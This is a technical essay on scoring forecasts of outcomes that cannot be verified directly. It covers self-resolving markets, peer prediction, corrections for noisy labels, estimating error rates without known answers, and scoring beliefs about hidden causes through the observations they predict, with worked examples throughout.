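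The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring in 2022, rewarding participants for guessing what other participants would say. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for this, for persuading others with good arguments, and for correctly predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic. For extinction itself, the organisers mostly relied on people with good track records to give their honest opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part, and that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

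Existential risk is a hard case for reciprocal scoring because private evidence about it is usually weak compared with what everyone has read. Suppose an honest forecaster would put 10% of the weight on her own evidence. If forecasters care equally about being right and matching each other, the same equilibrium calculation gives about 5%, so nearly half of what she could have added is lost. The loss is proportionally much smaller when private evidence is strong.

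### Markets that pay out at their own price

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price can serve as a forecast. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) explains why such markets work poorly for distant events. Traders lose interest, and money tied up for decades can't earn a return elsewhere. A contract on whether Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election without Russian interference could never pay out.

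The simplest self-resolving market pays out each contract at the market's own closing price, and traders don't know in advance when it will close. This makes manipulation much easier. Suppose most traders believe that an event has a probability of 0.30, and someone with a lot of money pushes the price up to 0.80. In an ordinary market, the others can sell contracts for $0.80 that they expect to pay out $0.30 on average, and their selling pushes the price back down. In a self-resolving market, they profit only if the price falls before the market closes. If they expect the manipulator to hold it at 0.80, they have no reason to sell.

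Even without a manipulator, traders have to guess the final price, whatever the truth is. Lehmann describes such a market as a bubble without a fundamental value. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams argue that traders may still bet on the truth, since they need something to coordinate on and the question is the only thing they can all see. They call this the face value hypothesis and compare it to the stock market, where traders react to company results partly because they expect others to. The comparison is imperfect because a share also entitles its owner to part of the company's profits.

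To test the hypothesis, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran pairs of markets that were identical except that one paid out on real events and the other on its own price. Trading was very similar in both kinds, but only six people took part (four students and two professionals), and Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams call their study underpowered. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reports a later experiment in which the two kinds of market had practically the same average accuracy. These results suggest that people can take such questions at face value, but they are weak evidence about markets where someone stands to gain a lot from a particular price.

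Lehmann also describes a prediction market on whether published studies would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices, and the market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. Lehmann notes that this isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because traders believed real outcomes would determine their payments.

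### Scoring against a later, better-informed forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a design with stronger incentives for honesty. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability once. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. It then scores everyone except the final k forecasters against the last forecast, and pays those k a flat fee. Lehmann considers the name a misnomer because the design is peer prediction carried out in sequence.

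The payment depends on how much a forecaster improved on the forecast before hers. Write q for her forecast, q′ for the previous one and r for the last one in the market:

payment = r × log(q / q′) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

This is the improvement in log score she would expect if the event happened with probability r. In the fabrication example, a first reader who sees "yes" moves the forecast from 10% to 30.8%. She earns 0.95 if the market ends at 87.7% and loses 0.22 if it ends at 2.7%.

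If she is honest and later forecasters believe her, her expectation of the final forecast equals her own belief. Later evidence may move the forecast either way, but she can't predict which. Honesty would therefore be optimal if her report didn't influence the final forecast, but later forecasters use it as evidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme example with two forecasters. The first forecaster's evidence should move her from 50% to either 49% or 99%, and the second has almost no evidence of her own. If the first should say 49% but claims 99%, the second believes her and also says about 99%. Under a plain log score against the final forecast, the first forecaster then gets −0.055 instead of the −0.693 she would get for reporting 49%.

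The solution is to let enough well-informed people forecast after her. In the fabrication example, a first reader who saw "no" expects to earn 0.040 by reporting honestly. The table shows what she expects to earn if she claims to have seen "yes".

| Readers who follow her | Expected payment for falsely claiming "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 0.038 |
| 2 | −0.034 |
| 3 | −0.084 |

If nobody follows her, she earns four times as much by lying as by being honest. If one reader follows her, lying pays slightly less, and as more follow, the later evidence increasingly outweighs her lie. Paying the final k forecasters a flat fee ensures that everyone who is scored has at least k others after her.

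### How many forecasters the market needs

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a general limit on how far a forecaster can expect the final forecast to differ from her own belief. The limit shrinks by a constant factor with each additional independent signal. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 21 later readers if their signals are right 80% of the time, or 149 if they are right 60% of the time. When signals are weak, it can therefore take many readers to guarantee that a lie gains almost nothing.

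They also give a formula for the number of later forecasters needed to make honesty strictly best. For readers who are right 80% of the time, the formula gives six, whatever the current forecast. The fabrication example shows that six is too few when the forecast is very close to 0 or 1. Suppose four readers in a row have said "no", bringing the forecast down to 0.04%. Even with six readers after her, a fifth reader who also saw "no" expects to score 0.00018 if she reports honestly and 0.00030 if she claims "yes", because later evidence rarely moves such a low forecast far enough to expose her.

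The gain from this lie is tiny, so honesty is still an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing only her own reports. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for approximate equilibria, and suggest choosing k for forecasts that are at least a small distance from 0 and 1. This restriction matters to an organiser asking about rare catastrophes, because honest forecasts of such events may lie outside that range.

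The random closing time keeps forecasters from knowing whether they will be scored. If the organiser wants to score about 20 people and k is six, the market should close with probability 1/26 after each report. Each forecaster then has a 79% chance of being followed by at least six others. If the closing time were known, the final six would know their fee was guaranteed and might not bother to think.

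If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on the previous one, so all the scored forecasters except possibly the first earn nothing. Repeating the forecast is still an equilibrium, but honest forecasters with useful evidence can expect to earn more.

### What the design assumes

The theorem requires forecasters to share a common prior, to reason perfectly and to care only about their average payment. Each possible signal must lead to a different forecast, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw. Signals must also be conditionally independent and neither too weak nor too strong. Ordinary prediction markets are known to reward honesty under roughly the same conditions, but without the limits on signal strength.

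Conditional independence matters more here than in an ordinary market. A later forecast is a good substitute for the truth only if the forecasters in between brought new evidence. If they all relied on the same newspaper article, the hundredth forecast may be no more accurate than the first, but the organiser would still treat it as better informed. In an ordinary market, the outcome would eventually expose the mistake.

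The design makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out. A wealthy trader can't hold the price, because each person forecasts only once and nobody can plan to be last. But if three of 30 forecasters want to push the forecast up, there is about a 10% chance that one of them sets the reference. This affects honest participants too. If one believes 0.30 but sees a 10% chance that a manipulator ends the market at 0.99, her best report is about 0.37, ignoring her own influence on the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several late forecasts, mainly to reduce the effect of uninformed participants. Averaging would also limit the effect of a single manipulator.

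Srinivasan and colleagues also consider running two separate markets and scoring each against the other, much like reciprocal scoring. Forecasters then can't mislead the market they are scored against, but they have a reason to move their forecasts toward the common prior, because they don't know what evidence the other market has. This incentive becomes negligible when both markets have enough independent evidence, as it does when large panels share information. They prefer a single market because splitting the forecasters leaves each market with only half the evidence.

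Srinivasan and colleagues' model assumes that forecasters get their evidence without effort. In practice, a forecaster who can see a long list of earlier forecasts may decide that further research isn't worth the trouble, in which case later forecasts add little. Srinivasan and colleagues leave modeling the effort of research, and testing the design experimentally, to future work.

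## Correcting a noisy stand-in for the outcome: surrogate scoring rules

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets treat other people's forecasts as the truth, so errors in those forecasts affect the scores. An organiser who knows how often a reference is wrong can correct for its errors, so that a forecaster's expected score is the same as if she had been scored against the real outcome. Liu and colleagues call scores corrected this way surrogate scoring rules.

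### References that are right on average

A reference probability that is right on average needs no correction, even if it is off on every question. Its variance adds the same amount to everyone's expected loss, so squared distance still rewards honesty and ranks forecasters by accuracy. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the reference is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.04, and a forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.05. Scored against the real outcome, their expected losses would be 0.21 and 0.22, which also differ by 0.01.

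Witkowski and colleagues call scores of this kind proxy scoring rules and show that ordinary proper scores are a special case, in which the reference is the outcome itself. An outcome is always 0 or 1, but it averages 0.7 if the true probability is 0.7. The choice of score also depends on whether the reference's mean or its median equals the true probability. Absolute error rewards exaggeration when the reference is an outcome of 0 or 1, but it is proper when the reference's median equals the true probability.

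Such references are hard to find. The average of several forecasts is often too cautious, because each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Two forecasters each flip it once in private and then forecast the next flip. If both got heads, each forecasts heads at 68%, but the two flips together justify 76%. If both had watched the same flip, 68% would be correct. An organiser who doesn't know how much evidence the forecasters share therefore can't tell how far to push their average toward 0 or 1.

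### Correcting a yes-or-no label

It is often easier to get a yes-or-no answer that is sometimes wrong. Suppose an organiser wants to score forecasts of whether published findings would replicate in a large, careful experiment, but can only run small, quick ones. The organiser uses the quick experiment's result as a label. The quick experiment fails for 20% of the findings that would replicate in the large one (error rate e1 = 0.2) and succeeds for 20% of those that wouldn't (error rate e0 = 0.2).

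If the organiser puts this label directly into the Brier loss, a forecaster who believes 0.8 does best by reporting 0.68, the probability that the quick experiment succeeds (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Meteorologists have the same problem with events that observers can miss or misreport. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper scores then favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth. If the quality of observations changes over time, the scores can also hide real changes in forecasting skill. Ferro's corrected scores solve both problems, and the paper's examples include tornadoes and aircraft icing.

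To correct the score, the organiser chooses a new pair of scores for the two labels. Write S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) for the ordinary scores of a report q when the outcome is yes or no, and R(q, 1) and R(q, 0) for the new scores when the label is yes or no. If the truth is yes, the label is yes with probability 1 − e1 and no with probability e1. For the average to come out right whatever the truth is, the new scores must satisfy

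(1 − e1) × R(q, 1) + e1 × R(q, 0) = S(q, 1)

e0 × R(q, 1) + (1 − e0) × R(q, 0) = S(q, 0)

Solving these two equations gives

R(q, 1) = [(1 − e0) × S(q, 1) − e1 × S(q, 0)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e1) × S(q, 0) − e0 × S(q, 1)] / (1 − e1 − e0)

Liu and colleagues took this formula from Natarajan and colleagues, who published it in 2013 for training classifiers on mislabelled data. It works with any proper score. For a forecast of 0.8, the ordinary Brier loss is 0.04 if the outcome is yes and 0.64 if it is no. If both error rates are 0.2, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.16 for a yes label and (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.84 for a no label.

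| Truth | Chance of a yes label (loss −0.16) | Chance of a no label (loss 0.84) | Average corrected loss | Ordinary Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A loss of −0.16 looks odd, because a perfect forecast has an ordinary Brier loss of 0. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that a corrected loss can be negative even when the original never is. The extra credit for a yes label makes up for the loss of 0.84 when a true yes is labelled no. A single corrected score therefore means little, and organisers should compare only averages.

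The correction can also be applied to the label itself, as Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, do:

corrected label = (label − e0) / (1 − e1 − e0)

In the example, a yes label counts as 1.33 and a no label as −0.33. If the truth is yes, the corrected label averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and if the truth is no, it averages 0. The corrected label is therefore right on average, like the reference in the easy case. The forecast's squared distance from the corrected label differs from the corrected Brier loss only by an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast.

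Liu and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best under two conditions. First, the label's errors must be unrelated to the forecaster's evidence once the outcome is fixed. Second, e1 and e0 must not add up to 1. Liu and Chen show that a label whose error rates add up to 1 carries no information. For example, an assistant who marks 30% of findings as replicable without looking at them has e1 = 0.7 and e0 = 0.3. If the sum is greater than 1, the formula still works, because the organiser can learn from a label that tends to be wrong.

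With more than two possible outcomes, the organiser needs to know how often each outcome is mislabelled as each of the others. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the label is right half the time and otherwise equally likely to be either of two wrong answers. The corrected score is then three times the ordinary score for the labelled outcome, minus the ordinary scores for the other two.

### Correcting a calibration curve

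Wrong labels also make well-calibrated forecasters look badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives many findings a 90% chance of replicating, and 90% of them really would. The quick experiment succeeds for only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them, so she looks overconfident. The organiser can correct each point on the curve with

true frequency = (label frequency − e0) / (1 − e1 − e0)

which gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.90.

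For rare events, even a low rate of false alarms matters a lot. If an event happens 1% of the time, and the label is "no" for 20% of real events and "yes" for 5% of other cases, then 5.75% of the labels are "yes". Without the correction, a forecaster who rightly says 1% seems to underestimate the risk almost sixfold.

Hanada and Futami point out that collecting more questions generally doesn't remove this bias, and taking a majority vote may not either. If the organiser runs three quick experiments for each finding and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Findings to which the forecaster gives a 90% chance are then labelled successes 82% of the time, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that 82% figure more precise. If she adjusts her forecasts to match the labels, her calibration gets worse. In Hanada and Futami's experiments, corrected estimates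 of calibration were close to those based on the true labels, while adjusting forecasts to uncorrected labels sometimes did harm.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, mention that the estimate is occasionally negative. For instance, if both error rates are 0.2 and 15% of labels are yes, the estimate is −8%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one an impossible estimate suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong.

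The formula also assumes that, among questions with the same outcome, the label's errors don't depend on the forecast. This fails if some questions are harder than others for everyone. Suppose labels are wrong 10% of the time on easy questions, where a forecaster often says 95%, and 30% of the time on hard ones, where she often says 60%. If she is perfectly calibrated, 86% of the labels for her 95% forecasts and 54% of those for her 60% forecasts are yes. An organiser who uses the average error rate of 20% would correct these figures to 110% and 57%. The first is impossible, but the second looks like slight overconfidence, so the error might go unnoticed.

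### Estimating the error rates

If the organiser can find out the truth for some questions, they can compare it with the labels to get the error rates directly. Without any known answers, the error rates are much harder to get, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need to know them the bottleneck in using such corrections. Liu and colleagues estimate the error rates from how often forecasters agree.

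In the fabrication example, suppose the organiser doesn't know that readers' signals are right 80% of the time or that 10% of studies are fabricated. Each study goes to three readers who answer yes or no. Over many studies, the organiser finds that:

- one randomly chosen reader says "yes" 26% of the time
- two readers both say "yes" 10% of the time
- all three say "yes" 5.84% of the time.

Write m1, m2 and m3 for these shares, P for the share of studies that are fabricated, h for how often a reader says "yes" about a fabricated study (1 − e1), and l for how often she says "yes" about a sound one (e0). If readers' errors are independent given the truth, then

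m1 = P × h + (1 − P) × l

m2 = P × h² + (1 − P) × l²

m3 = P × h³ + (1 − P) × l³

From these equations, the organiser can calculate the sum and the product of h and l:

h + l = (m3 − m1 × m2) / (m2 − m1²) = 0.0324 / 0.0324 = 1

h × l = (m1 × m3 − m2²) / (m2 − m1²) = 0.005184 / 0.0324 = 0.16

The two numbers that add up to 1 and multiply to 0.16 are 0.8 and 0.2. If h is 0.8 and l is 0.2, both error rates are 20% and the first equation gives P = 0.1, so the organiser has recovered all the unknowns.

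But h could also be 0.2 and l could be 0.8. In that case, 90% of studies are fabricated and readers are wrong 80% of the time. Both possibilities predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The organiser therefore has to know whether yes or no is the more common outcome. This is easy for fabrication but could be hard for a new kind of question. Choosing wrongly reverses the scores, so a forecaster who believes 0.8 does best by reporting 0.2. If the outcomes are almost evenly split, chance variation in the answers can also lead the organiser to the wrong solution. Liu and Chen suggest adding questions with known answers to make one outcome clearly more common. Hanada and Futami instead assume that a particular annotator does better than chance.

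Agreement between two readers isn't enough to identify the error rates. The first two shares, 26% and 10%, would also occur if half of all studies were fabricated and readers said "yes" to about 44% of those and 8% of the sound ones. But then three readers would all say "yes" only 4.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that a fourth reader adds no further information about the share of fabricated studies or the two error rates.

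Probability forecasts must first be converted into yes-or-no labels. Liu and colleagues do this at random, so a forecast of 0.7 becomes a yes with probability 0.7. To score a forecaster, the organiser uses the label from one randomly chosen peer and estimates that label's error rates without using the forecaster's own reports, so that she can't change the correction by changing her forecasts.

### Estimating each person's error rates

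Dawid and Skene (1979) solved a similar problem in medicine decades earlier. Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess about each patient, such as the majority opinion, and works out how often each doctor disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

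Dawid and Skene's model makes the same key assumption, that errors are independent once the truth is fixed. It gives each observer separate error rates, while Liu and colleagues need only the average rates for a randomly chosen peer and can calculate them in one step. Walter and Irwig explain why three observers are still enough when their error rates differ. Each observer has two error rates, so with the frequency of the condition there are seven unknowns. The observers' yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns whose frequencies add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent frequencies for estimating the unknowns. With two observers, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies.

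Walter and Irwig applied the model to the readings of three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition.

| Radiologist | False alarms | Missed cases (standard error) | Missed cases if the majority were always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 23.5% (11.2) | 14.5% |
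| 2 | 3.5% | 35.6% (17.1) | 25.0% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 25.1% (11.9) | 15.8% |

Treating the majority opinion as the truth would make the radiologists look more reliable than they do under the model, because it hides the cases that most of them missed. The estimates of missed cases are also very uncertain, since only about 90 men had the condition. Scoring forecasts of rare events is likely to raise the same difficulty, because even a large set of questions may include too few events that happened to estimate e1 precisely.

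Hanada and Futami describe a method that needs only two annotators. The organiser splits the questions into a high-forecast group and a low-forecast group, and compares the annotators' answers in each. This gives six equations for six unknowns, namely the four error rates and the frequency of the event in each group. The forecasts don't have to be calibrated, but the event must be more common in one group than in the other. The method suits a fixed AI model better than a paid forecaster, who could influence the estimated error rates by changing which questions fall into each group.

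### How much data the correction needs

The correction gets the average right but makes individual scores noisier. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 or 0.64 against real outcomes, a gap of 0.60. When both error rates are 20%, its corrected losses are −0.16 and 0.84, a gap of 1.00. Dividing by 1 − e1 − e0 widens every such gap, so the variance of the score grows roughly as 1 / (1 − e1 − e0)². The variance is 2.8 times as large at these error rates and 25 times as large when both are 40%.

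These factors are exact when yes and no are equally likely. Liu and colleagues' formula for the variance also depends on how often the label is yes, so rare events require more labelled questions. The table shows how many labelled questions an organiser needs to match the precision of 100 questions with real outcomes, assuming the error rates are known.

| Both error rates | If half the outcomes are yes | If 10% of the outcomes are yes |
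|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156 | 256 |
| 20% | 278 | 594 |
| 30% | 625 | 1,558 |
| 40% | 2,500 | 6,767 |

In MacKay's example, the less accurate forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions. That chance rises to 27% if the organiser uses corrected labels with error rates of 20%, and to 42% if the error rates are 40%.

Turning peers' forecasts into labels at random can make scores much noisier than necessary. In the fabrication example, honest readers report either 0.308 or 0.027, so a random draw gives a yes for only 25% of fabricated studies and 8% of sound ones. This multiplies the variance by 35. If the organiser instead counts every forecast above 10% as a yes, the label matches the reader's signal, which multiplies the variance by only 5.9.

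Using several labels per question also reduces the number of questions needed. With error rates of 20% and evenly split outcomes, averaging the corrected scores from five independent labels lowers that number from the 278 in the table to 136. Hanada and Futami show how to weight annotators to reduce the variance further when some are more reliable than others.

### When the estimated error rates are wrong

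Wrong error rates cause a bias that more questions won't remove. Suppose both true rates are 0.2, as in the replication example, but the organiser assumes something else:

| Error rate the organiser assumes | Corrected frequency for findings that replicate 90% of the time | Best report for a forecaster who believes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 110% | 0.95 |

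Forecasters gain by hedging if the organiser underestimates the labels' error rates, and by exaggerating if the organiser overestimates them. A small mistake in the assumed rates matters much more when the labels are poor. If the true rates are 0.20 and the organiser assumes 0.21, each corrected loss for a forecast of 0.8 changes by about 0.017. If the true rates are 0.40 and the organiser assumes 0.41, each loss changes by about 0.167, roughly ten times as much.

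Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on this effect for any bounded score, which also grows as 1 / (1 − e1 − e0)². Dividing by an estimate of 1 − e1 − e0 can produce very large scores when the estimate is close to zero, so they recommend paying everyone nothing then. Hanada and Futami derive a similar limit for calibration. If both error rates are off by at most 0.03 and the estimate of 1 − e1 − e0 is 0.6, the mistake adds at most 0.03 / 0.6 = 5 percentage points to the error in the average gap between forecasts and true frequencies. They note that this limit depends on the true error rates, so nobody can calculate it from the data alone.

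### When honesty is the best strategy

Liu and colleagues combine the corrected score with error rates estimated from peers. They prove that, with infinitely many questions and forecasters, honesty is a best reply to any uniform strategy the others use. If the others' average forecast carries any information about the outcome, honesty is strictly best, and a forecaster's expected score is exactly what it would be under the ordinary proper score. The theorem has four assumptions:

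- The questions are independent of one another and alike in advance, so each forecaster's evidence is equally reliable on all of them.
- Once the outcome is fixed, one forecaster's evidence is unrelated to another's.
- One outcome is more common than the other, and the organiser knows which.
- Each forecaster uses the same strategy on every question.

The peers don't have to be honest. If they all halve their probabilities, they produce fewer yes labels, but the estimated error rates change to match, and the corrected score stays right on average. If they all reverse their forecasts, the organiser can use knowledge of which outcome is more common to tell that the labels are mostly wrong.

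Surrogate scores also measure calibration, unlike scores based only on mutual information. A forecaster who believes 0.8 but reports 0.4 raises her expected Brier loss from 0.16 to 0.32, and the organiser can detect this because the estimated error rates connect the labels to the outcome.

With finite data, the estimated error rates are approximate, so a forecaster might gain slightly by reporting a probability a little different from the one she believes. If forecasters can only report whole percentages, honesty is still best once there are enough questions and forecasters, because lying by even one percentage point would then lower her expected score by more than the remaining error could raise it. In Liu and colleagues' tests on 14 datasets, corrected scores followed ordinary ones less closely when each question had only four or five forecasts.

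The method suits only some kinds of question because it assumes conditional independence. Liu and colleagues say it can also work for matters of judgment, such as whether an essay is well written, provided that the essay's quality is the only reason readers' opinions agree. A shared taste for long words, for example, would violate the assumption.

The assumption that questions are alike can fail even if nobody shares evidence or taste. Suppose readers in the fabrication example are wrong 5% of the time on half of the studies and 35% on the other half, so their average error rate is still 20%. They now agree more often than constant error rates would predict, which makes the three equations overestimate how common fabrication is. The equations give P = 24%, e1 = 32% and e0 = 13% instead of 10%, 20% and 20%. An organiser who can tell the two kinds of study apart should estimate readers' error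 rates on each kind separately, but each group then needs enough fabricated studies.

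## Scoring beliefs about hidden causes through the observations they predict

Surrogate scoring needs a label for every question, even if the label is often wrong. When the question is about a hidden cause, such as whether one person or two broke into a house, the only labels may be other people's opinions. But a forecaster who thinks there were two burglars will expect different forensic laboratory results from one who thinks there was one. The organiser will eventually see those results, so they can score forecasts of them with an ordinary proper scoring rule, without asking any peers.

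### From a belief to a forecast and back

Write H for the hypothesis that there were two burglars, and x for the laboratory finding a second stranger's DNA on a window frame. Suppose a forecaster gives x a probability of 90% if H is true and 20% if it is false, since an innocent visitor might have touched the frame. If she believes H with probability 0.6, her overall probability for x has to be

P(x) = P(H) × P(x if H) + P(not H) × P(x if not H) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

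With more than two hypotheses, the sum has one term for each. The organiser can also run the calculation backwards. If the forecaster gives x 90% under H, 20% otherwise and 62% overall, her implied belief in H is

(0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.6

This is the same formula we used to correct label frequencies in the previous section. The DNA result is in effect a noisy label for H, with error rates of 10% and 20%, except that the forecaster supplies the error rates herself.

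The incentive to be honest depends on how strongly the observation is related to the hypothesis. If her belief is 0.6 but she forecasts x as if it were b, her expected Brier loss rises by 0.49 × (0.6 − b)², where 0.49 is the square of the gap between 90% and 20%. If the two probabilities were 55% and 50%, that factor would be 0.0025. Rounding would also matter much more, because overall forecasts of 52%, 53% and 54% would imply beliefs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

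The calculation works only if the forecaster's numbers fit together. If she gives x 95% overall, her implied belief in H is 107%, so she has contradicted herself. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent language models for this kind of inconsistency. Each model received a short set of records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and had to infer a hidden fact from them. Potash asked in separate conversations for the probability of the hidden fact, the probability of a target claim under each possibility, and the overall probability of the claim. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the overall probability differed from the one implied by their other answers by less than two percentage points on average. The largest gaps came from other models, on claims with several linked parts and evidence described only in words.

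Asking the same question in different words can show how serious an inconsistency is. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but most of GLM's inconsistency changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. More of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Within every model tested, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, so the organiser also needs to score her forecasts against what happens.

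### Adding up the scores

Suppose the laboratory tests three surfaces, one after another, and the results are independent given the number of burglars. A second forecaster agrees with the 90% and the 20% but gives H a probability of only 0.1. The first two samples contain a second stranger's DNA and the third doesn't. After each result, the organiser scores both forecasts, and then the forecasters update their beliefs.

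| Result | First forecaster's probability for it | Log score | Second forecaster's probability for it | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA found | 0.620 | −0.48 | 0.270 | −1.31 |
| DNA found | 0.810 | −0.21 | 0.433 | −0.84 |
| No DNA found | 0.122 | −2.10 | 0.315 | −1.15 |
| All three | 0.0614 | −2.79 | 0.0369 | −3.30 |

The probabilities in the last row are the products of those above them, and the log scores are the sums. This follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first result, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

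log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ given x₁) + … + log P(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is the log score of one forecast. The left side is the log marginal likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster's beliefs as a whole gave to everything that happened. "Marginal" means averaged over the hypotheses:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = the sum over all hypotheses h of P(h) × P(x₁, …, xₙ if h)

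For the first forecaster, this is 0.6 × 0.081 + 0.4 × 0.032 = 0.0614, the same number as in the table.

The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is called a Bayes factor. Here it is 0.0614 / 0.0369 = 1.66, and its logarithm is the difference between the two total log scores. Someone who had thought the two forecasters' beliefs equally credible should now put 62% on the first forecaster's. This is weak evidence, but the factor could not have been much larger. The results are 2.5 times as likely with two burglars as with one (0.081 against 0.032), so 2.5 is the largest possible Bayes factor between forecasters who differ only in their belief in H. It would take one forecaster certain of H and another certain of the opposite to reach it. With these results, a forecaster certain of H would also outscore everyone who was less sure, so the organiser needs many break-ins to find out whether a forecaster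 is right to say 60%.

The British statistician Philip Dawid built a general approach to statistics on forecasts of this kind. He introduced it in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) as the "prequential" approach, a word that combines "predictive" and "sequential". His *Prequential Analysis* explains that an observation never contributes to its own forecast. A detective, for example, gets no credit for explaining a clue after seeing it. This rule avoids making a method look better than it is.

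*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that Dawid's approach also allows losses other than the log score. With these losses, the total can depend on the order of the results. If the sample without DNA had come first, the first forecaster's total Brier loss would have been 1.09 instead of 0.95, but her total log score would have been the same. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) proves that when the order of the data carries no information, only the log score guarantees a coherent comparison of models. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) nevertheless develops comparisons with other proper scores. It uses one-step-ahead forecasts to make the comparison consistent, meaning that with enough data it should select the right model.

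### Different beliefs with the same forecasts

Different beliefs about hidden causes can produce the same forecasts. Suppose a machine makes three kinds of coin, which land heads 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. One forecaster thinks half the coins are of the first kind and half of the third, so her weights are (0.5, 0, 0.5). Another thinks every coin is fair, so his weights are (0, 1, 0). Both give heads a 50% chance. If the organiser tosses each coin only once, no score can separate the two forecasters, however many coins are tossed.

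Tossing the same coin twice does separate them:

| Event | Weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) | Weights (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two heads in a row | 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 | 0.25 |

After seeing one head, the first forecaster raises her probability of heads on the next toss to 82%, while the second stays at 50%. If she is right about the coins, her log score is higher by an average of 0.22 per coin. After ten coins, her expected lead is 2.2, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 9.

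Two tosses are enough to recover any set of weights on these three kinds, because the probabilities of one head and of two heads determine two of the weights and the third is the remainder. But they aren't enough if the machine might make other kinds. Suppose a third forecaster thinks that 32% of the coins are two-headed, 32% are two-tailed and 36% are fair. Her forecasts match the first forecaster's for every sequence of up to three tosses. They first differ at four tosses, where the first forecaster gives two heads and two tails, in any order, a probability of 5% and the third gives it 13.5%.

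In general, a belief can be scored only to the extent that changing it changes the joint distribution of what people can observe, which is the probability of every combination of observations. The probability of each observation on its own may not be enough, as the coins show. If two beliefs imply the same joint distribution, a forecaster expects the same average payment from any given report under either belief, so no scoring rule can give her a strict incentive to report whichever of the two she holds.

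Before asking anyone for a forecast, an organiser can check this by calculating the joint distribution for one set of weights, then changing the weights and calculating it again. If the distribution stays the same, the organiser needs another kind of observation.

### Hypotheses that agree on everything

Sometimes no further observation can distinguish between two causal models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) mentions two models of an object's mass. In one, the mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds, and in the other, the mass in pounds determines the mass in kilograms. Since one number always fixes the other, both models predict the same measurements.

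The organiser can still score the total probability that a forecaster gives to hypotheses that predict the same observations. Suppose she gives 0.5 to two burglars, 0.1 to a single burglar who planted exactly the traces that two would leave, and 0.4 to an ordinary single burglar. Her score on the laboratory's results depends on the combined 0.6, but not on how she splits it between the first two hypotheses.

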